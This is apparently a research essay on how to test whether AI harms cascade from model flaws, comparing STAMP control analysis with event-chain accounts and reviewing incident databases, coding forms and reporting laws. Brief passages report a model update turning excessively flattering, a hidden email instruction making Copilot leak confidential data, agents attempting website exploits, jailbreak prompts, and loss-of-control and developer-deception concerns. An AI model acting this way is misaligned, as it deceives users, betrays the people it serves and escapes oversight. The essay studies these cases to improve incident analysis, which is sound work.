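The sepsis case shows what the method might add to an audit of the model. In this hypothetical scenario, an audit could find the alert accurate and fair, yet a doctor who trusted it too much could still miss a diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with experts, but did not compare them with later harm. Their work shows that analysts can use STPA on AI, but not how well it anticipates real incidents.

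The worked example in PHASE also shows how easily an analysis can return to treating a model flaw as the starting point. It concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One of the listed hazards is that the model cannot predict reoffending accurately. This names a component, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. A system-level hazard would be that a court detains someone who poses little risk, which could result from a bad prediction, a misreading by the judge, or a law that gives the score too much weight.

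Two papers on humans losing control of AI add detail to the upper parts of the control structure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe layers of managers, executives, regulators and laws above the people who operate an AI system. They analyze in detail only the bottom loop, in which humans control a process that includes AI. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent in that loop because AI can act much faster than people.

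Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a typical company that develops advanced AI and uses coding agents internally. They found no named person or team responsible for four control actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a system. They found someone named who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could shrink it. They acknowledge that companies may have filled these gaps privately. The findings still suggest asking, for any control structure, who owns each action, who can reverse it, and whether they can do so in time. The ranking model would do badly on these questions if any manager could extend it to disability benefits but only the ministry could withdraw it.

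### Leveson's case against event chains

Leveson has long argued that chains of events leave out too much. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), she wrote that methods built on failure events and linear causality cannot handle software errors, complex human decisions or organizational risks well. Dobbe applies this argument to AI, using two car crashes as examples.

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla first explained the crash as a short chain of events, in which neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, so nobody braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that Tesla had not designed it to recognize a truck crossing the car's path. Dobbe concludes that the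 company should either make crossing trucks detectable or restrict the vision system to situations where its errors cannot become dangerous.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak driver supervision, and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

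Both cases count against an investigation that stops at the model or the driver, but they are weaker evidence against the general claim that failures follow one another in a chain. Someone could describe the Uber crash as a weak safety culture that led to poor supervision, then to an inattentive driver, and then to a death. Shappell and Wiegmann's four-level scheme for air accidents could easily accommodate that sequence. Even described this way, the crash contradicts the claim that harm starts in the model.

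Leveson and Thomas have a more precise objection. They say that analysts can safely break a system into a chain if the parts behave the same alone as together, each event depends only on its immediate neighbours, there are no feedback loops, and interactions can be studied in pairs. The condition about neighbours closely matches the conditional independence that a simple cascade implies, so a study of one deployment could test whether the objection applies to it instead of assuming the answer from the presence of software.

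They also object to assigning probabilities to chains, arguing that software and people do not fail at random. This is partly right for language models, because researchers can measure how often a model is wrong on a given set of questions, but the rate may not carry over to other uses. For example, the models in the experiment on causal caution were far less careful with practical questions than with academic ones, so an agency that relied on the academic figure would badly underestimate its risk.

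Leveson and Thomas overstate their case when they write, after a series of examples, that none of the problems stemmed from the failure of individual components. In one example, aircraft batteries malfunctioned twice in two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the equipment meant to clear the smoke, which was a design flaw, but a component had certainly failed first. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper about STAMP on MIT's website, makes the more careful claim that many losses still come from component failures, but that harmful interactions between working parts are becoming more common.

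### Making the control account refutable

In its broadest form, STAMP is compatible with so many explanations that hardly any incident could count against it. Leveson and Thomas say that it omits no causes and that the chain model is a subset of it, so even an incident that fits the cascade perfectly also fits STAMP. And since almost any accident would have been preventable with some additional control, an analyst can almost always find one that was missing. A defender might reply that STAMP is a guide to what investigators should look for, and that its value lies in the improvements it leads to. That is a reasonable defence of STAMP as a method, but it does not show that weak control explains AI incidents better than model flaws do.

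A testable version has to make a narrower claim, for example that weaknesses in the control structure predict harm better than the model's error rate does. It also needs a rule to limit hindsight. Analysts could draw the control structure from documents that predate the incident and judge missing controls by the standards of the time, as in a test of the cascade.

The control account's most distinctive prediction is that harm often occurs when no component has failed. The quota of 50 suspensions would produce such cases even with a perfect ranking. If coders found that the harm in nearly every incident depended on a failed component, the control account would lose much of its advantage. Coders would have to compare each component with its written specification. Otherwise, one coder could call the Mars lander's software defective because it shut down the engines too early, while another could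 say it worked because it met its requirements. Dobbe points out that large language models lack proper safety requirements, so they have no specification to meet or violate. Incidents involving such components need a separate category, so that they don't count as evidence for either account.

If weak control causes harm, we should also often find early complaints, appeals or worried emails that did not reach anyone with the power to act. Finding such gaps in feedback in incidents is not enough, because they may be just as common in deployments without serious harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful deployments had no route from complaints to the people in charge. If 80 of 100 similar deployments without serious harm also lacked one, the gap would not help explain the harm. If only 30 did, the odds of a gap would be about nine times as high in the harmful group, since (80/20) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 9.3.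 Even then, a third factor such as a small budget could produce both the gap and the harm. The prediction would also fail if the people in charge usually received the warnings in time and had the means to respond. Supporters of STAMP could then blame bad incentives, but they would have to include incentives in the test from the start.

The control account also predicts that harm will return after someone fixes only the model. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz where pilots kept breaking the brake pedals. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when a plane stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they would in a real aircraft. The best solution was to change the software to give them that feedback, rather than strengthen the pedals. For an AI system, researchers could record the harm before and after a model upgrade while the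 organization stays the same. The result favours the cascade if harm falls in proportion to the model's errors and stays down, and the control account if people make the same harmful decisions for other reasons.

In the equally informative reverse experiment, the agency would keep its old ranking model but send investigators the results of every appeal. If the control account is right, wrongful suspensions should fall, including those that began with a typing error or an outdated memo. The best design would give one group of offices a better model, a second the appeal results, a third both, and a fourth neither. If wrongful suspensions closely followed the model's error rate and the appeal results made no difference, the control account would have failed in a setting where it should do well.

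Researchers can also test whether STPA identifies the causes of accidents in advance. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons, analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. Their handbook gives no numbers. Such a test should count how many scenarios each method produces and how many accidents it catches. A list of 400 scenarios that includes nine out of ten later incidents may be less impressive than a list of 20 that includes seven.

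The analysts are another source of uncertainty. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people working from the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. At least two teams should therefore analyse each system independently, before they know whether it caused harm. If one team finds that a feedback route is missing and the other includes it, the disagreement has to count as measurement error, regardless of which account it would have supported.

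## Choose the incidents and record what happened at each level

No existing source offers both an unbiased sample of AI incidents and enough evidence about each one to judge all four levels. Before coding the incidents, a researcher has to ask who added each case to a collection and what that person could see.

### Who selects the cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors judge whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or should be left out. The database's stated subject is "harms or near harms realized in the real world", and its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that most of its top contributors come from civil society, so it records little of what happens inside companies and governments.

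The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software for its first search of the world's news. In November 2026, it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's total. Hazards explain part of the gap, such as a September entry on a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a smaller repository that also accepts public submissions. It held 1,478 entries when Popchanovska and colleagues imported it for their 2026 study. Its entries list the developer and the deployer separately, which helps when coding organizations. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", which would exclude harm that builds up slowly or stays private.

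The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by severity, type of risk and cause. It adds no new cases, so it has the same gaps as the AIID.

Yearly totals from these collections can change after publication. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Both numbers come mainly from the AIID, which keeps revising past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. More than 30 of them date from 2025, so a new count for that year would probably exceed 362. The OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's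 *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, but neither this count nor the AIID's measures how often AI causes harm.

Official inquiries can uncover the most because investigators with legal powers can demand emails and question managers. That is how inquiries into the British Post Office's accounting software and several welfare systems established what happened at the institutional level. But governments usually order an inquiry because harm has already spread, so a sample of inquiries would show spreading harm in nearly every case.

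Court records come from lawsuits and prosecutions, so they tend to cover people's conduct in detail and the model hardly at all. Popchanovska and colleagues traced news records of *Mata v. Avianca* and two similar cases, in Utah and California. Every record reported legal consequences, but none reported a lasting change at the organizational level. Judgments may have similar gaps, because a judge deciding on sanctions has little need to know why a tool invented a case or what the firm has since done about it.

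AI companies' post-mortems are most informative about the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes to its training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and they can't easily check it. Reports written by victims are least informative about the model. After AI agents run by a testing firm attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, Epoch published an account that named no models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

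| Source | Who selects the cases | Size | Levels it shows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submitters and editors | Numbers up to 1,828 (November 2026) | Individual, and public responses by institutions |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans news | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Individual, and public responses by institutions |
| AIAAIC | Public submitters and editors | 1,478 entries in a 2026 study | Individual, and some of the organization |
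| MIT tracker | The AIID's submitters and editors | Drawn from the AIID | Same as the AIID |
| Official inquiries | Governments, usually after serious harm | Few | Potentially all four |
| Court records | Claimants and prosecutors | No common count | Individual and organization |
| Company post-mortems | The company | No common count | Model |

A study could draw a random sample of incidents from the AIID or AIAAIC and then look for inquiries, judgments and post-mortems about each one. It should not add incidents just because they are well documented, since the best-documented incidents are usually the ones that spread furthest.

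### Why incidents alone cannot give a transmission rate

A transmission rate is the number of errors that spread divided by the total number of errors, and a collection of incidents provides only the first number. It may list 20 chatbot errors that became policy without showing whether the chatbots made 500 errors altogether or 50,000.

Selection can also make two levels look related when they are not. Imagine 1,000 deployments in which a model flaw and an organizational failure each occur 20% of the time, independently of each other. A database records an incident whenever at least one occurs.

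| | Organizational failure | No organizational failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | 40 recorded | 160 recorded |
| No model flaw | 160 recorded | 640 not recorded |

Across all 1,000 deployments, organizations fail in 20% of cases with a model flaw (40 of 200) and 20% of cases without one (160 of 800). But among the 360 recorded incidents, organizations fail in 20% of those with a model flaw and 100% of those without one, a correlation of −0.8. Leaving out the deployments where nothing went wrong makes flawed models appear to protect against bad management, an effect known as Berkson's paradox.

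Selection can also bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose journalists report half of the deployments with both a model flaw and an organizational failure, a tenth of those with only one, and 5% of those with neither, perhaps because somebody misused a working system. The database would then contain 20 incidents with both failures, 16 with only a model flaw, 16 with only an organizational failure and 32 with neither. Organizations would fail in 56% of the recorded incidents with a model flaw and 33% of those without one, which looks like a cascade.

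A simple formula covers both examples. Let s stand for the share of each kind of deployment that gets into the database. The odds ratio that a researcher observes is the true one multiplied by

(s_both × s_neither) / (s_model only × s_organization only)

In the first example s_neither is zero, so the observed odds ratio is zero. In the second, the multiplier is (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.5. Anyone who repeats Li and Harris's search for statistical links between levels, using AI incidents, therefore needs some idea of these four shares, because selective news coverage alone may produce such links.

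The best remedy is to start with deployments instead of incidents. A researcher could list every agency that bought a certain chatbot in a given year and follow all of them, including those that never made the news. Following them all is expensive, and serious harm may be too rare to appear in a small group. Comparing harmful deployments with similar harmless ones, as in the test for missing feedback, is cheaper, but it doesn't give the absolute rate of harm unless the researcher knows how many deployments each group represents.

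An industry can estimate how many incidents its records miss. Wei and Heim cite a study which concluded that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI incidents. Companies' automatic monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

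### What the rules and the press leave out

A database's admission rules may decide part of the question in advance. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints that the AI Incident Database's editors were holding back until someone documented the misidentification of a Palestinian. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy, but the database only admitted incidents that would not have occurred without the AI system, and human guards might have imposed similar harm anyway.

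That requirement is almost the same as the dependence part of the cascade claim. Applied strictly, it would keep many cases that count against dependence out of the database. The AIID has since loosened its definition, but a researcher should still record which rules applied when each case was added.

McGregor and colleagues also proposed the term "variant" for a repeat of a known incident with the same system, causes and kind of harm. This saves editors a lot of work, since a chatbot may make the same mistake thousands of times. But in the benefits case, the cases of two hundred claimants who received the same template letter could be recorded as variants of one incident. The number of incidents would then not show how many people were harmed.

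Rules built around single events also miss harm that accumulates across many events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drafted criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and tried them on ten documented cases. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, which was sudden and severe. They worked less well for the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, because each image on its own fell below the threshold for severe harm. The Grok case and psychological harm to chatbot users qualified only after the team grouped events with a common cause.

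Gomez and colleagues use "standing conditions" for ongoing harms that have no clear beginning or end. Damage to institutions is often like this. If claimants gradually stop appealing because they expect to lose, no single event prompts a journalist to report it. An incident database will therefore tend to understate harm at the last level of the cascade. A study that follows deployments month by month would be more likely to detect it.

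Editors' attention also distorts the record. At least 13 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton, who edits the AIID, had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the roundup's mix of subjects, with 27 incidents under scams and fraud and only 8 under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions. A sample with these proportions would contain many cases of people deliberately misusing AI and few involving agencies like the one in the benefits case.

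Researchers who rely on news reports can easily mistake an unreported response for no response. The language model that Popchanovska and colleagues used to find responses to incidents returned "No mitigation taken" for 2,803 of the 9,705 entries, including 5% of the AIID's, 18% of AIAAIC's and 35% of the OECD's. The label covered both articles that mentioned no response and articles that described no AI incident at all, so the sevenfold gap between the OECD and the AIID probably overstates the difference in how often companies failed to respond. A second model checked a sample of the results and judged all 26 of the "No mitigation taken" labels correct, but this only confirms that the articles mentioned no response.

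How a study treats reports that don't discuss the model can change its main result. Suppose that of 100 incident reports, 40 describe a model flaw, 20 explicitly rule one out and 40 do not discuss the model. Counting the last group as "no flaw" gives a rate of 40%, while dropping it gives 67%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and a study should publish that range.

### A form for each incident

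The form below has a row for each event, with its level, time, evidence and confidence. Several rows can share a level, because an organization may fail both before and after the model does. The entries come from the invented benefits case, with dates and documents added.

| Level | What happened | Time | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | The agency skipped a test that its procurement policy required | January | The policy, and a purchase file with no test report | Known |
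| Model | The chatbot applied a rule on regular income to a one-off payout | 4 March | Chat log | Known |
| Individual | The caseworker accepted the answer without checking it | 4 March | No note of a check in the case file | Potential |
| Organization | The agency copied the reasoning into a template letter | 20 March | The template's edit history | Known |
| Institution | Claimants lost faith in appeals | – | Nobody has compared appeal rates | Unknown |

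The court's ruling eleven months later goes on a separate list of responses, for the reasons given earlier.

"Known" and "potential" come from Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Their taxonomy classifies an AI system's goal, such as translation, the methods behind it, such as a transformer neural network, and the technical causes of its failure, such as skewed training data. For each label, the annotator marks the passage in the report that supports it, explains the reasoning in a comment, and chooses "known" for near certainty or "potential" for a likely guess. In the first 41 incidents they annotated, 51% of the labels were only potential, which suggests that the origin of an incident is often hard to establish from news reports.

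The form adds two labels to theirs. "Unknown" means the sources give no information, and "checked" means somebody looked for a failure and found none. An autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall in November 2026 on the first day of a trial, and the city's notice gave the cause as unknown and under investigation. A coder should enter "unknown" for the model and return to the case later.

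A test of the cascade should avoid two features of Pittaras and McGregor's system. The system covers only technical causes, so it could make an organizational failure look like a problem with the data. It also has annotators consult the labels of similar past incidents when a report lacks technical detail. This is a sensible way to guess, but an early mistake can spread to later cases, which then appear to confirm it. Coders testing the cascade should label each incident without seeing how others have labelled similar ones.

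The evidence column should contain the source's exact words and the name of the system they refer to. When Popchanovska and colleagues checked 375 statements that a language model had extracted from articles, 87% were faithful, and most of the others left out a hedge or the name of whoever had made the claim. For example, "The lawsuit alleges that nobody tested the chatbot" can easily become "nobody tested the chatbot". They also describe an article about ChatGPT's false murder story that mentioned Apple suspending an unrelated news tool, which the classifier recorded as a restriction on ChatGPT.

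A second part of the form covers the links between rows. For each link, coders record how the first event led to the second and what would probably have happened without the first event.

| Link | Evidence of a mechanism | What would have happened otherwise | Confidence in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing test → wrong answer in use | The standard test includes a one-off payout | The agency would probably have found the error before launch | Potential |
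| Wrong answer → caseworker's decision | The decision quotes the chatbot | Colleagues without the chatbot decided similar cases correctly | Potential |
| Caseworker's decision → template | The template repeats the decision's wording | The agency would have kept the old template, which was correct | Known |
| Template → loss of faith in appeals | None | Nobody knows | Unknown |

The counterfactual column is the one to trust least, because coders can almost always imagine a world in which the harm did not occur. They should cite something that happened elsewhere, such as decisions by colleagues without the chatbot, or write "unknown". As recorded on this form, the benefits case contradicts the origin part of the cascade claim, since the agency's failure came first. It gives some support to the transmission and dependence parts up to the level of the organization, but does not settle whether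 they hold for the institution.

### Explaining the model's part

If a row contains only "the chatbot gave a wrong answer", readers can't tell whether the fault lay in the chatbot. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents with AI agents into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and methods, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the available tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They use this term without assuming that an AI system has a human-like mind.

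Each type of factor leaves traces in different records. For the benefits chatbot, the possibilities include these:

| Possible explanation | Type of factor | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model on an old rulebook | System | Training documentation and change logs |
| The caseworker forgot to mention that the payout was a one-off | Contextual | The caseworker's question |
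| The chatbot's search tool returned only the rule on regular income | Contextual | The text that the tool passed to the model |
| The model had the right rule and misapplied it | Cognitive | The full input, the answer and any written reasoning |

The second explanation would move the first failure from the model to the individual. A news report would rarely contain enough detail to rule it out, and even technical reports can leave such questions open. In 2025, researchers showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instruction for a genuine request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

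Logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under a 30-day rule, the log of the caseworker's conversation would have been deleted about ten months before the court annulled the decision. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. To protect privacy, they would put only redacted extracts in the incident report and give investigators the full logs on request.

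Their scheme works better for filling in the model row of the form than for describing the whole incident. It treats system and contextual factors as leading to cognitive errors, which then lead to the incident. Applying that order to the agency and the courts as well would assume the causal chain that the study is meant to test.

### Measuring whether coders agree

At least two people should fill in the form for each incident without consulting each other. The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of their agreement, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will match most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

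κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Popchanovska and colleagues publish the counts needed to work this out. They had a language model and two human annotators label the responses to 300 incidents. One label was access management, meaning controls on who may use a system and for what purpose. The model and the second annotator both applied it to 43 incidents. The model alone applied it to 2, the second annotator alone applied it to 9, and neither applied it to the other 246.

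- Observed agreement: (43 + 246) / 300 = 0.963.
- The model used the label for 45 incidents (15%) and the annotator for 52 (17.3%).
- Chance agreement: (0.15 × 0.173) + (0.85 × 0.827) = 0.729.
- Kappa: (0.963 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729) = 0.865, calculated from the unrounded figures.

Two pairs of other categories in the same comparison have identical counts. Each rater's totals match those in the other comparisons, which is evidence against a copying error. Such coincidences are also more likely because the sample included no more than about 50 of the model's labels for most categories.

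The two humans agreed less with each other than the model did with either of them. Their kappa for access management was 0.703. For protections against conflicts of interest, they gave the same answer for 97% of incidents, yet kappa was only 0.17. Almost all of that agreement came from incidents where neither applied the label, and both applied it to just one. Institutional damage may be similarly rare in a sample of AI incidents, so a high percentage of agreement about it would mean little.

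Coders agree even less often on a whole incident. The two annotators chose the same set of labels for only 27% of the 300 incidents. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of the four parts of the cascade claim, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four for only about 66% of incidents (0.9 to the fourth power). A study should therefore report kappa for each part and how often coders agreed on all four.

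Some judgments are difficult even for experts. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents across ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. It was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on everything tested, but only after the team had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test. The team plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

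Language models could make it affordable to code thousands of incidents, but agreement between a model and human annotators does not show that a label is right. Popchanovska's annotators and model all worked from the names of the categories, without the definitions, so they could agree perfectly and still be wrong about what the researchers meant. A report that leaves out the organization's part in an incident can also mislead people and models in the same way.

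### What mandatory reports could add

New laws require companies to report some incidents to governments, and these reports could provide information about the levels that journalists rarely see. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so these reports will also over-represent cases where the AI's role is easy to see.

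The wording on causes tends to favour the chain account. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which called for "the chain of events" behind a serious incident and "a root cause analysis" but did not explain how to carry out that analysis. A company using such a template will probably report a sequence with a single starting point, whether or not the incident had one. Researchers who later code those reports may find many cascades for that reason alone. A template would be fairer to both accounts if it also included questions about earlier warnings, missing checks and who could have stopped the harm.

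California's law, SB 53, covers a much narrower set of events involving the most advanced models. These include deaths or injuries after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from catastrophic risks, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. Reports under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but they don't have to analyze causes. The benefits case would not qualify in California, though in the EU it might count as a breach of fundamental rights.

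Researchers will probably not be able to read most of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and instead provides for annual summaries of anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027. The AI Act requires the authorities that receive reports to maintain confidentiality. Totals might show how many incidents of each kind companies report, but they cannot show which level failed first in a given incident.

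Some secrecy may be justified. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account, because people disclose less when they expect a penalty. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, technicians and other staff. Regulators could take a similar approach to AI by giving vetted researchers access to redacted reports. To test the cascade, researchers would need those reports to keep the dates, the order of events and the evidence for each link.

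## Check the claim against samples of hundreds of incidents

Most mandatory reports will stay confidential, so researchers who need hundreds of AI incidents still have to use the public databases. Several groups have coded samples of that size since 2024. None scored the four parts of the cascade claim (origin, order, transmission and dependence) separately, but their counts provide evidence on some of them. Most of this evidence concerns origin, and the results on origin are inconsistent. One study finds failures from a model's development in 24% of incidents, while another traces harm to the system's capabilities in 58%.

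### Six routes to harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms by which AI systems cause harm in practice. Hoffmann found them by looking for recurring patterns in more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already annotated these incidents.

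| Mechanism | Example | Does the model have to malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | An app built to make fake nude images | No |
| Misuse | Forum users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate | No |
| Attack on the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | The attacker provokes it |
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home care for over 19% of beneficiaries | Yes, if biased output counts |
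| Failure of human oversight | A driver who stops watching the road with driver assistance on | Usually |
| Integration harm | Starbucks software that gave staff unpredictable shifts | No |

CSET had not chosen the first incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but it was unclear from the reports which. Some incidents had more than one mechanism.

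If the model failed first in all 89, the origin part of the claim would hold in slightly under half of the sample. Allowing only for sampling error, the share in the whole database would be about 38% to 51%. But Hoffmann points out that AI failures mean either that existing tests are not good enough or that developers and deployers did not apply them properly. In the second case, an organization may have failed before the model did.

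One British case shows how the choice of label can affect whether an incident counts as a cascade. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English exams for others, and the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree to invalidate a result. Employees invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann presents this as a failure of human oversight, because a review of all the decisions together would have exposed the problem, but it also looks like a cascade from a model to the state.

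Integration harm is the clearest challenge to the claim about origin. After Chicago's police deployed ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire, they sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. Officers then responded more slowly to 911 calls and were less likely to make an arrest. The emergency service got worse, which is an institutional harm, and this could have happened even if every alert had been correct.

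CSET counts an event as AI harm only if a direct link connects the system's behaviour to the harm, and it calls the events between deployment and harm the "chain of harm". Every incident that passes this test contains a chain, so finding chains among them is no evidence that AI harm usually takes that form. The chain also starts at deployment, so if an agency skips a test while buying a chatbot, that failure cannot be the first link.

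The database may bias the results in the same direction. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database is mainly intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers, and its focus on avoiding implementation failures encourages an emphasis on technical causes. Hoffmann adds that journalists probably under-report unspectacular mechanisms such as integration harm.

### Who misused what, and who got hurt

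The results differ for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure |
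|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, meaning false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | A use the developer did not anticipate (6) |

Model flaws appear mostly in the second row. The design row also includes 25 incidents with poor training data, which can make a model's output biased or wrong. Even if all 25 count as model flaws, the total is at most 143 incidents, or 29%. Developers decide whether to collect people's data without consent, and a model trained on that data may work perfectly.

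The coding rules make these numbers hard to compare with Hoffmann's. Li and colleagues recorded the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", and could list several. In the benefits case, the caseworker's failure to check is closer to the harm than the chatbot's wrong answer. For the other two hundred claimants, the agency's template letter is closer still. A rule that favours the nearest cause will therefore tend to undercount early model errors.

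Coding only the nearest causes will also hide most sequences. The four rows add up to 540 for 499 incidents. If each incident has at least one code and counts no more than once in each row, at most 41 incidents (8%) were coded with failures from more than one stage. A cascade should produce many such combinations, but coders who looked only for the nearest causes would have missed most of them.

When a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This is defensible in a catalogue of risks, but a study of whether harm spreads should record such outcomes as unknown. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as "strictly correlative".

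Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Autonomy harms, such as impersonation, were the largest category, and all but one of the 178 cases fell on people or organizations other than the user. All but one of the 106 political and economic harms fell on society. In a typical case, someone makes a deepfake to defraud or humiliate a stranger. The model does what the user wants and the user causes the harm, whereas in the cascade account the model misleads its user.

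Some incidents in the sample look like the start of a cascade. Several people submitted false information from a chatbot to a court, and Li and colleagues coded these incidents as both hallucination and improper use because the user had not verified the output. They judged that the harm required both failures. This supports dependence between failures, at least up to the individual level. But the whole category of harms to human rights and civil liberties contains only 14 cases, so these court incidents make up less than 3% of the sample. This evidence also doesn't settle whether they damaged the courts.

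### Why the counts disagree

In an earlier analysis of 639 incident reports, Velázquez and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about victims. They had language models classify what harm occurred, where it originated and whom it affected. They found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

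Li and colleagues explain the contrast by the type of AI. Velázquez and colleagues included many kinds of system, and generative AI makes it much easier to target somebody who never touches the system. Li and colleagues also cite a separate study of speech generators, which likewise found that most harm fell on people other than the user. Their explanation is plausible, but Li and Velázquez's studies also used different coders and may have defined interaction differently. Li and colleagues required interaction to be direct and intentional. Under that definition, a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition did not interact with the system, though another coder might say he did when it scanned his face.

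Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They applied the classification method of Velázquez and colleagues to the 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025, and the largest share involved malicious use and misinformation. Human coding alone therefore does not explain why misuse features so heavily in the newer work. A better check would be for both teams to code the same incidents and report generative AI separately from other AI.

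The two studies agree more about how incidents originate than about who is harmed. Velázquez and colleagues traced most incidents to the interaction between people and AI, as Rao and colleagues report. Similarly, 60% of the generative AI incidents involved a failure in use.

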